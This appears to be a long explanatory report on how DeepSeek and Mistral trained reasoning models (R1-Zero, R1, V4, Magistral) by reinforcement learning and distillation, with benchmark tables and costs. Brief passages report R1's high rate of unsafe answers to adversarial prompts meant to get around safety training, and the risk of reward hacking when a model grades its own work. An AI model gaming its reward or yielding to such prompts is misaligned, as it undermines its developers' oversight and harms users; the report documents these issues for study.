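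DeepSeek concludes that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages. The counts of reflective words are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because longer responses contain more of most words. If responses also became five to seven times as long, the model used reflective words at the same rate as before. The surge in "wait" also came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit, which may have contributed. Word counts also can't show whether rechecking corrected any mistakes.

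DeepSeek's best-known example has the same weakness. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x$$

where a is greater than 1. A version of R1-Zero from partway through training squared both sides twice and arrived at an equation with x<sup>4</sup> in it. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. The published excerpt breaks off as the model is about to square both sides for the second time again. The model clearly started over, but the excerpt doesn't show that this led anywhere. Nor does it settle whether the base model could already reflect in this way, which is a dispute of its own.

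### What R1-Zero did badly

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between Chinese and English. It then gave the user only the final answer, with no explanation. It also became worse at following instructions. On IF-Eval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit requirements such as a format, R1-Zero scored 46.6%, compared with 58.6% for the base model and 86.1% for the chat model V3.

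These faults are expected given the reward, which depended on a correct answer and on markers around the reasoning. DeepSeek did not reward the model for writing clearly or for handling requests outside mathematics, code, science and logic. On Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several programming languages, R1-Zero solved 12.2% of the tasks and V3 solved 49.6%, although R1-Zero was much better at competition programming.

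### The four stages of R1

| Stage | Starting weights | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cold start | V3-Base | SFT on thousands of rewritten R1-Zero solutions | Dev1 |
| 2. Reasoning | Dev1 | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Dev2 |
| 3. Broad fine-tuning | V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 samples, mostly from Dev2 | Dev3 |
| 4. Final | Dev3 | Reinforcement learning with verifiable and preference rewards | R1 |

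Stage 3 goes back to the base model. DeepSeek set aside the weights from the long reinforcement learning run in stage 2 and kept only the solutions that Dev2 had generated, which R1 was trained to imitate.

For the cold start, DeepSeek collected thousands of problems, had R1-Zero solve each several times, and kept the solutions that were correct and readable. People rewrote some of these in a conversational style. A language model rewrote the rest using those as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 also translated the reasoning into the language of the question and added a short worked solution for the user.

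*DeepSeek-R1* justifies this stage as a way to avoid the unstable early phase of reinforcement learning from a base model. The later Nature paper says the motive was mainly to improve the product, because users find reasoning more engaging when it sounds like a person thinking. The rewritten solutions therefore use "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and states that the lively tone mostly reflects its own design choices. This makes R1's tone poor evidence of what reinforcement learning produces without guidance.

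The second stage trained reasoning with nearly the same settings as R1-Zero, with a limit of 32,768 tokens and the added reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek set the clip ratio ε to 10, far above the usual 0.2, which raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 11. The lower limit becomes −9, which never applies because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so the clip is almost switched off. DeepSeek explains that a low value removes too many tokens from the update, and that a high one can make training unstable.

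**Broad fine-tuning.** For the third stage, DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each reasoning problem from Dev2 and kept the correct ones, much as STaR had done in 2022. It could now include problems that a simple program can't mark, because DeepSeek-V3 compared the answers with reference answers. DeepSeek also threw out solutions with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. This produced about 600,000 samples. Another 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and many came from V3's own training data. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* breaks down the total:

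| Type | Samples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the samples, while science and logic together make up less than 3%. DeepSeek had V3 write out reasoning before responding to some of the general requests, but not to simple messages such as "hello". Nearly all the samples contain a single question and response, which DeepSeek thinks may limit R1 in longer conversations.

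**Final reinforcement learning.** The last stage ran for 1,700 steps and used the learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the final 400. The helpfulness model scored only the final response, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness model, which DeepSeek trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored both the reasoning and the response. DeepSeek lowered the temperature to 0.7 because higher values produced incoherent text at this stage.

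### What each stage added

DeepSeek tested the model after every stage. The first three rows of the table show results on LiveCodeBench's programming problems, grouped by difficulty. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high-school students. On Arena-Hard, a GPT-4 model judges responses to difficult user requests.

| Test (%) | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 98.1 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
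| LiveCodeBench, medium | 58.8 | 73.3 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 17.1 | 23.2 | 30.4 | 33.2 | 34.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1 solved twice as many hard programming problems as R1-Zero. The reasoning stage brought the largest gain, 7.2 points. Broad fine-tuning added 2.8 points and the final stage added 1.3.

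Dev1 was already 6.1 points ahead of R1-Zero on these problems, even though it had only imitated a few thousand of R1-Zero's solutions. DeepSeek had filtered those solutions for correctness, which may explain part of the lead. R1-Zero may also have lost points for badly formatted code. Neither explains why Dev1 fell behind R1-Zero in mathematics, by 19 points on AIME and 30 on CNMO. DeepSeek attributes this gap to the small size of the cold-start set.

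The later stages recovered the loss on AIME but not on CNMO or GPQA Diamond, where R1-Zero outscored the finished R1 by 9.3 and 4.3 points. DeepSeek reports both differences as statistically significant. The cold start may not be the only cause, because R1-Zero had trained with responses of up to 65,536 tokens, twice the limit in R1's reasoning stage. R1's extra stages mostly improved its coding and made it more usable, with little or no gain in mathematics and science.

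Dev3 scored slightly higher than Dev2 on AIME and on hard programming problems, although it had no reinforcement learning of its own and learned from Dev2's solutions. Once a strong model had written enough correct solutions, the same base model could match its results by imitating them. DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples to train its smaller distilled models.

The final stage raised R1's Arena-Hard score by almost 17 points, but part of that gain is suspect because DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on comparisons that V3 made using Arena-Hard's own prompt format. This made R1's training close to the test itself. Human votes are better evidence here. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous responses. That ranking adjusts for style, such as length and formatting.

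Students sat AIME 2024 months before July 2024, when V3-Base's training data ends, so the model could have seen the questions in a form that DeepSeek's filter missed. DeepSeek therefore also tested R1 on an AIME paper from 2025, which the model can't have seen. R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15, or 75%, compared with 12 for o1, 3.3 for V3 and 6.2 for human participants. The small drop from R1's 79.8% on AIME 2024 suggests that leaked questions explain little of that score.

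### The cost, and the models that were too small

DeepSeek puts the cost of all this at 147,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Part | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

R1-Zero accounted for more than two thirds of the total cost, at roughly 4 cents for each of its 5.3 million responses. R1 was cheaper partly because it could start from R1-Zero's solutions.

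The $294,000 is the cost of repeating the successful runs, starting from V3-Base. It does not include training that base model, without which the runs would not have worked. It also leaves out the wages of the people who rewrote and checked solutions, and the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a model of about 30 billion weights.

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their responses grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves and did not use the extra length effectively. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion weights improved substantially.

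DeepSeek concludes that reinforcement learning from a base model works only if the model is large. The base model's earlier training seems to matter too, because DeepSeek later got clear gains from Qwen2-Math-7B, which is the same size as the model it first failed with but which Alibaba had specialized in mathematics.

### More unsafe answers

DeepSeek also compared the safety of R1 and V3, using 1,120 questions in Chinese and English. A version of GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time in a sample. DeepSeek then repeated the test with adversarial prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training. The table gives the share of unsafe responses:

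| Model | Ordinary questions (%) | Adversarial prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |

The filter is a separate system in DeepSeek's own service. It compares the user's message with a list of keywords and sends any conversation that matches to V3, which reviews it against a set of safety rules. The service can then withdraw the response. With the filter on, R1 gave few unsafe responses to adversarial prompts, mainly because the system refused 87.3% of the prompts. Anyone who downloads R1's weights gets the model without this protection, and DeepSeek advises developers to build a similar filter.

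The safety gap between R1 and V3 depends on the test and is largest under adversarial prompts. Without the filter, R1 averaged 85.9% on six public safety benchmarks and V3 averaged 91.5%, where higher is safer. DeepSeek links R1's weakest result on these benchmarks to copyright, since R1 would write out song lyrics on request. Across 50 languages, the two models were almost level, at 74.2% for R1 and 75.3% for V3.

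These results can't establish that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems is to blame, because V3 and R1 share a base model but differ in nearly everything after it, and DeepSeek gives no comparable scores for Dev1, Dev2 or Dev3. Another possible cause is that R1 trained with the harmlessness reward for only 400 steps. DeepSeek's researchers do warn that reasoning itself can be dangerous, since a model that plans better can also give more workable instructions for causing harm.

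R1 also couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, and it might reason and reply in English when a user wrote in a language other than English or Chinese. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, it scored 49.2%, only 7 points more than V3. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because each attempt takes so long to check.

### From R1 to V4

DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 but lists no R2 among its releases. Instead, it made reasoning part of its main V series. In December 2025, it presented V3.2 as a "reasoning-first" model for agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps (DeepSeek, 2025).

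V3.2 kept GRPO, with changes to stabilize longer training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes two for handling responses generated by slightly outdated weights. One multiplies each token's KL estimate by the probability ratio ρ to remove the bias from sampling the token with the old weights. The other leaves a response out of the update if it scored below average and the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated it. Below-average responses are the risky ones to reuse because the current model may no longer make those mistakes. DeepSeek also found that the best KL penalty strength varies by subject.

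DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, more than twice as many as R1, and can take in a million tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still begins with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, using settings close to those of its earlier models. But it now trains a separate model for each area, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions, and then combines more than ten of these models into one.

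R1's last stage had mixed all the rewards in one run of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek replaced that kind of stage in V4 with on-policy distillation, partly because mixing often makes a model worse in some areas. The combined model, or student, writes its own responses. At each token, training pulls its probabilities toward those of the specialist for that kind of task. With p<sub>i</sub> for the i-th specialist and w<sub>i</sub> for the weight it receives, the student minimizes

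$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_i)$$

If the student gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. A method that needs less compute uses only the token the student wrote, and gives either −0.59 or 1.61. That estimate is right on average but noisy, so DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Dev3 had copied another model's finished solutions, while V4 gets guidance on every token of its own attempts.

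DeepSeek also stopped using the type of reward model that R1 had learned to exploit. For tasks that a program can't check, the model being trained now judges responses itself using a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. *DeepSeek-V4* reports robust scores from only a small amount of human labelling. But letting a model grade its own work creates an obvious risk of reward hacking, and in earlier experiments with rubrics, even strong outside judges gave credit by mistake.

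DeepSeek trained R1 to reason before most of its answers, whereas V4 has one mode without reasoning and two with it. DeepSeek trained specialists for each mode with different length penalties and limits. In the highest mode, the system also adds the instruction "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and tells the model to write out every step, so DeepSeek still uses a prompt on top of training to get more reasoning. When V4 works with tools, it keeps its earlier reasoning throughout the conversation, while V3.2 discarded it whenever the user sent a new message.

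The updates since then have focused on agent tasks and efficiency. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) reports that in July the official release of V4-Flash, the smaller version, far outperformed the V4-Pro preview on agent benchmarks. In October, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017, which it advertised as scoring higher than its predecessor with shorter outputs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). R1-Zero, by contrast, had improved as its responses grew longer.

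## How Mistral trained Magistral Medium

Mistral trained Magistral Medium with reinforcement learning alone, whereas DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1 on solutions from another reasoning model. Mistral's researchers wanted to know how much a large model could improve through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek had asked much the same question with R1-Zero, but started from a different kind of model.

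### Starting from an instructed model

Mistral trained Magistral Medium from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, which it had already trained to follow instructions, rather than from a base model like the one used for R1-Zero. Such a model can put its reasoning and answer in the places the verifier checks from the first training step. It is also a fairer baseline, because it is much less likely than R1-Zero's base model to lose points for not following the template.

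The drawback is that an instruction-tuned model may already have learned to reason at length. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had learned from R1's solutions during its instruction training. "Reinforcement learning alone" therefore describes only the last stage of Magistral Medium's training and does not cover what the model had learned before.

In a separate experiment, Mistral fine-tuned Mistral Medium 3 on about 1.3 million responses from public datasets that other developers had generated with R1, then applied reinforcement learning using its hardest problems. *Magistral* reports that the reinforcement learning added more than 12 points on AIME 2025 and about 5 on LiveCodeBench, which brought the model level with R1 in mathematics and code, but its score on GPQA Diamond fell from 72.9% to 71.0%. Mistral did not use this version for Magistral Medium.

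In August 2025, a former employee alleged that Mistral had secretly distilled its latest language model from DeepSeek and presented it as a success of reinforcement learning, according to *Mistral Accused of Misleading AI Model Origins and Benchmark Results* (2025), an entry in an OECD database of AI incidents. The entry's summary doesn't name the model. The allegation is unproven, and it is hard for outsiders to check against Magistral Medium because Mistral did not release that model's weights.

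### Harder problems and longer responses

A model learns nothing from problems it always solves, so Mistral divided the run into stages. When performance levelled off, Mistral made the training set harder by adding difficult problems it had filtered out earlier or by removing problems the model now always solved.

Mistral also wanted the responses to keep getting longer. When their length levelled off, Mistral raised the length at which the penalty begins from 16,000 tokens to 24,000, and later to 32,000. DeepSeek had similarly doubled R1-Zero's limit late in the run. In both cases, responses grew longer partly because of the researchers' decisions and partly because of what the model learned.

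Longer responses take more memory because a language model stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. Mistral compensated by generating fewer responses at once and by reducing the number in each batch from about 8,000 to 4,000 and then to 2,000. If the batch size and the length limit changed together, the most tokens a batch could hold without penalty fell from about 128 million to 64 million, even though each response could be twice as long.

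### Generating responses without waiting

Generating responses takes up much of the computation in this kind of training. The simplest procedure is to start a batch, wait until every response is complete, update the weights and repeat. DeepSeek ran these steps in turn for R1-Zero. But responses vary in length, and Mistral found that the longest took up to five times as long to generate as the shortest.

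Suppose a machine generates ten responses in parallel. Nine take one minute each and the last takes five. If the machine finishes all ten before starting any new ones, it does 14 minutes of generation when it could have done 50, so 72% of its capacity goes unused. The machines that update the weights also sit idle until the batch is complete.

Mistral's system avoids this by running three kinds of program at once:

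1. Generators write responses continuously and start a new one whenever another is finished.
2. Verifiers score the finished responses.
3. Trainers collect the scored responses until they have a full batch, update the weights and send the new weights to the generators.

When new weights arrive, the generators replace the old ones and continue unfinished responses from the next token, so a single response may come from more than one version of the model. Copying the weights directly between graphics processors takes less than five seconds, even for large models.

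After an update, the key-value cache still contains results from the old weights. Recomputing them would take time, and Mistral found it could skip this step without harming performance. Its researchers suggest that the probability ratio in GRPO may also compensate for the outdated cache.

A system that never waits could easily favour short responses. If the trainers took only the first responses to finish from each set, the model would rarely learn from long ones. Mistral lets every response finish, so long responses arrive later but are still used in training. It defines a batch by the number of responses instead of the number of tokens. Early in training, when responses are short and the generators work faster than the trainers, finished responses wait in a queue. Mistral limits the size of this queue so that the responses don't become too outdated.

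Responses in a batch vary widely in length. Each trainer split its share into blocks of a fixed number of tokens, and any unused space in a block was wasted. Mistral sorted the responses from longest to shortest and put each one into a block that still had room, which reduced the wasted space by 19%.

### How large a batch should be

If the generators are working on many more responses than a batch contains, the weights change several times while they write a typical response. The number of model versions a response spans is roughly the number of responses in progress divided by the batch size. With 4,096 responses in progress, that is about four versions for batches of 1,024 and about one for batches of 4,096.

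Mistral tested the effect of batch size by training a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, with 4,096 responses in progress and batches of 1,024 to 8,192. When each batch produced a single update, batch size made little difference to the reward for a given number of processed prompts, although training became less stable at 1,024.

Splitting a batch of 8,192 into several minibatches, with one update for each, was more harmful. With more than two minibatches, performance was worse than when Mistral collected a smaller batch. The model had already changed by the time it trained on the later minibatches, so their responses came from older weights, whereas each small batch came from newer weights. For the final training, Mistral made one update per batch and kept the number of responses in progress to at most twice the batch size.

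DeepSeek had split each set of 8,192 R1-Zero responses into 16 minibatches and still got good results. Mistral's limit of two minibatches may not apply to DeepSeek's system, because Mistral tested a much smaller model and its responses could already contain tokens from more than one version of the model.

### The prompt during training

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, but the prompt still affects what the model learns. Let s be the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every question, q the question and o the response. Training increases the expected reward

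$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid s, q)}\big[R(o)\big]$$

The prompt affects which responses the model is likely to sample, so a prompt that makes useful but unusual approaches more likely gives reinforcement learning more examples of them to reinforce.

Mistral used the same system prompt for mathematics and code. It instructed the model to draft its thoughts as an inner monologue, as if working through an exercise on scratch paper, and to be "as casual and as long as you want" until it was confident of the answer. The model should then write a short summary in the user's language that includes every critical step. According to *Magistral*, training was quite sensitive to this prompt. The "as casual and as long as you want" wording raised entropy, but Mistral gives no figures for how much this improved the final scores.

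Unlike R1-Zero's template, Mistral's prompt encourages long, informal reasoning from the start. Magistral Medium is therefore weaker evidence than R1-Zero that such reasoning emerges from the rewards alone. DeepSeek also needed fine-tuning to make its model explain its answers to users, but Mistral's instruction-tuned model could follow the prompt's request for a summary. It could do this even though the reward did not measure the summary's quality.

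The prompt remained useful after training, even though training had made long reasoning much more effective. In September 2025, Mistral's *Magistral Small 1.2*, the guide to a later version of the smaller model, still recommended a system prompt with the words about being casual and long.

### What the training improved

The table compares Magistral Medium's scores with those of its starting model and those DeepSeek published for R1. Mistral averaged AIME scores over 64 runs and LiveCodeBench scores over 16. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects, and Mistral used only those without images.

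| Test (%) | Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral Medium | Gain | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.8 | 73.6 | 46.8 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.2 | 64.9 | 43.7 | 70.0 |
| MATH-500 | 91.0 | 94.3 | 3.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA | 59.6 | 70.8 | 11.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 29.1 | 59.4 | 30.3 | 65.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 20.3 | – |
| Aider-Polyglot | 28.9 | 47.1 | 18.2 | 53.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.4 | 9.0 | 4.6 | 8.6 |

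Magistral Medium reached 90.0% on AIME 2024 with a vote among 64 samples. On AIME 2025, training raised the voting score from 30.0% to 83.3%, or from 9 of the 30 questions to 25. Magistral Medium did somewhat worse on the 2025 papers than on the 2024 ones, but so did Mistral Medium 3, so the 2025 questions may just have been harder.

Training removed more than a third of Mistral Medium 3's errors on MATH-500, though the gain looks small because the model already solved 91% of the problems. On GPQA, the model gained 11 points and came within a point of R1, although only R1's reinforcement learning had included science questions.

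Mistral Medium 3 scored about the same on both versions of LiveCodeBench, but Magistral Medium gained 10 points less on the newer one. Some of the older problems may have resembled those in Mistral's training set, though the scores alone can't show this.

Mistral compares its gains with the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which is 40.6 points on AIME 2024. That comparison somewhat favors Mistral's method, because V3 had already learned from R1. R1-Zero is a closer match, since DeepSeek also trained it without a cold start. In DeepSeek's later paper, it scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, a little above Magistral Medium, but only 50.0% on LiveCodeBench v5. Magistral Medium may have done better on code because Mistral had twice as many programming problems as DeepSeek lists for R1, and because an instruction-tuned model probably formats code correctly more often. The models differ in too many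 ways to isolate either effect.

Reinforcement learning did not damage the abilities that Mistral Medium 3 already had, even without a KL penalty. Its score on Mistral's own version of IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, rose from 86.8% to 87.4%. Its score on an internal test of function calling, in which a model uses outside tools, rose from 87.2% to 87.4%. R1-Zero, by contrast, had become worse at following instructions.

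### Reasoning in other languages

To test Magistral Medium in other languages, Mistral translated AIME 2024 and had the model reason and answer in the language of each question:

| Language | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| English | 73.6 |
| Spanish | 69.3 |
| French | 68.5 |
| German | 66.8 |
| Italian | 66.7 |
| Russian | 65.0 |
| Chinese | 63.7 |

The losses of 4.3 to 9.9 points amount to between one and three questions out of 30. The training problems included all six other languages, so the table doesn't show how accurate the model would be in languages they didn't include.

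### From mathematics to code, and from text to images

The gain on GPQA suggests that training on one kind of problem can help with another. Mistral tested this more directly by training a model with 24 billion weights on mathematics alone, and the same model on code alone:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench v5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.2 | 22.7 |
| Mathematics only | 62.5 | 38.3 |
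| Code only | 49.7 | 42.7 |

Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 15.6 points, more than three quarters of the gain from training on programming. Training on programming raised the AIME score by 17.5 points, 58% of the gain from training on mathematics. The model must have learned something useful for both, such as working for longer or checking intermediate results. However, the two subjects are quite close, because competition programming often requires mathematical reasoning and both have answers that a program can check. The test therefore can't show how far the benefit extends to subjects such as law or history.

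Training Mistral Medium 3 on text alone also improved its answers to questions about images, although Mistral had expected that they might get worse. The model takes in images through a vision encoder, a component that converts them into a form the language model can use. Its score rose by 5 points to 70% on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with diagrams, charts and other pictures. On the two parts of MMMU-Pro, a harder version, its score rose by 4.4 points to 57.9% and by 12 points to 52.1%.

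In one of Mistral's examples, the model has to identify which of four arrows, pointing to bonds in and between water molecules, marks a hydrogen bond. It first states that hydrogen bonds form between molecules. It then goes through the arrows, rules out the three that point to bonds within a molecule, and checks its choice before answering.

Once the model has recognized what the arrows point to, the rest of the task is reasoning in text. This fits Mistral's finding that the model improved most on science questions that needed such reasoning. The result does not mean that training on text improved how the model perceives images.

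### Reward and response length

Mistral's researchers describe longer responses as the main resource behind the improvement. Their evidence comes from a 24-billion-weight model that they trained with reinforcement learning alone. They saved copies of its weights throughout the run and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the two directions in which the weights had changed most. They then created new versions of the model by moving the final weights w* by different amounts along these directions, c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub>:

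$$w(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = w^* + \alpha_1 c_1 + \alpha_2 c_2$$

Each version answered 512 prompts 16 times. As the researchers moved the weights along one path, responses became longer and the average reward increased, until the responses ran into the length penalty and the maximum length. For versions whose responses averaged between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens, the reward without the length penalty followed a simple pattern:

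$$R \approx a + b\log L$$

Here L is the average length, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Under this formula, each doubling of length adds the same amount to the reward. Going from 3,000 to 6,000 tokens raises the reward as much as going from 1,500 to 3,000, but adds twice as many tokens.

The pattern doesn't prove that length caused the improvement. The researchers found the directions from how the weights changed during training, when the model's accuracy and response length were both increasing. Moving the weights back along those directions would undo both changes, even if the extra length had contributed little to accuracy. Liu and colleagues had already found, by experimenting with GRPO's loss formula, that responses can grow without a matching gain in accuracy.

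Mistral's next family of reasoning models provides better evidence that length matters. *Ministral 3* reports that a significant share of responses hit the 32,000-token limit during reinforcement learning. Raising the limit to 80,000 let the models finish their reasoning on the hardest problems and further improved their results. This shows that too low a limit can worsen a model's results, but not that a model which already finishes its reasoning would benefit from writing more.

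### What became of Magistral

Mistral released version 1.1 of both Magistral models in July 2025. Magistral Medium's scores hardly changed, and some fell slightly. Version 1.2 followed on 18 September and was much stronger, though Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that Mistral had released it quietly and called it a minor update. Mistral gives these scores for a single sample:

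| Magistral Medium | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench v5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73.6 | 65.0 | 70.8 | 59.4 |
| 1.1 | 72.0 | 61.0 | 71.5 | 59.4 |
| 1.2 | 91.8 | 83.5 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

On AIME 2024, one response from version 1.2 was about as accurate as a vote among 64 responses from version 1.0. Mistral's list of updates includes shorter answers to easy requests and fewer responses that never end, but no change in training that would explain the improvement. Version 1.2 was also the first released version to accept images, although Mistral had measured the benefits for images in June.

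Ministral 3, released in December 2025, still had separate reasoning models, but Mistral no longer relied on reinforcement learning alone. It first fine-tuned the base models on reasoning traces and then used Magistral's version of GRPO. These models solved hard problems well but were weaker in ordinary conversation. Mistral therefore added a final stage in which the model writes two responses to a request, a reward model predicts which one people would prefer, and training makes that response more likely. Mistral removed the reasoning before scoring, so the reward model scored only what the user would read.

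*Ministral 3* also describes an attempt to make the ordinary chat models reason at greater length by adding long reasoning traces to their training data. Their science and mathematics scores improved, but their normal replies began to include second-guessing and backtracking, which Mistral considered unsuitable for a chat model. A single model for both chat and long reasoning therefore needed a way to switch the long reasoning on and off.

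In March 2026, Mistral (2026) presented Mistral Small 4 as its first model to combine Magistral's reasoning with the abilities of its separate image and coding models. Users could set the reasoning effort to "none" for quick replies or to "high" for responses as long as Magistral's. In April, Mistral Medium 3.5 combined instruction following, reasoning and coding in one set of 128 billion weights, and let users set the reasoning effort for each request (Mistral's *Remote agents in Vibe*). It replaced Magistral in Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot.

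Mistral then withdrew the separate models. It declared Magistral Small 1.2 outdated on 30 April 2026 and Magistral Medium 1.2 on 22 May, and scheduled both for retirement on 31 July, according to *Mistral* by ChangeRadar, which tracks changes to AI services. Anyone who had downloaded Magistral Small could keep using it.

Mistral continued this approach with Mistral Large 4, a model with 1 trillion weights, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish details of its post-training methods. It released the weights later that month, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Mistral reports that this extra training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents working in a command line, from 28% to 41% and cut output tokens by 30%. By contrast, higher rewards had come with longer responses in Magistral's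 training. The released model has low, medium and high reasoning modes, with high as the default. The low mode replaces the preview's option to turn reasoning off.

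## Small models, by distillation or by reinforcement learning

A developer with access to a strong reasoning model can train a small one in two ways. In distillation, the strong model (the teacher) writes solutions and the small model (the student) learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the small model attempts the problems itself and learns from its scores. "Small" here means up to about 32 billion weights, compared with R1's 671 billion.

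DeepSeek and Mistral each chose a small model and tried both distillation and reinforcement learning on it. DeepSeek got far better results from distillation. Mistral found the two about equal and got its best results by combining them.

### What each method needs

Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions, after the developer has discarded those that are wrong or hard to read. It needs the teacher's full reasoning, so a model like o1, which shows users only a summary, can't be the teacher. However, the student can learn from solutions to problems it would never have solved itself.

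Reinforcement learning needs a verifier instead of a teacher, but it works only if the small model can already solve some of the problems. It also takes much more computation than distillation, because the model has to write millions of responses and gets only one reward for each, while a distilled model gets a target for every token.

### DeepSeek's result

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models on the roughly 800,000 samples it had prepared for R1, making two or three passes through the data. It did not apply reinforcement learning afterwards, although its researchers expected this could improve the models substantially. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives these scores for a single attempt. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

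| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
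| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest model easily beats GPT-4o in mathematics but does much worse than GPT-4o in science and programming. Its GPQA score is not far above the 25% that guessing would give. DeepSeek started the 1.5B and 7B models from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, which may partly explain why the smallest model is stronger in that subject.

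*Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the 7B model scored 46.5% on AIME 2024, nine points below DeepSeek's own figure. The model also scored 43.1% on AIME 2026, which students took about a year after DeepSeek released it, so leaked questions explain little of its ability. The model it started from scored 1.9% on AIME 2024 and 0.2% on AIME 2026.

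To find out whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps. At 512 responses per step, the model wrote over five million responses, more than six times the number of samples in the distillation set. The result, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, was well behind the distilled version of the same base model:

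| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2024, maj@64 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

On AIME, a single response from the distilled model was more accurate than a vote among 64 responses from the model trained by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is cheaper and more effective for small models. That holds for a developer who already has R1, which itself had to be trained by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek adds that going beyond what people can do may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

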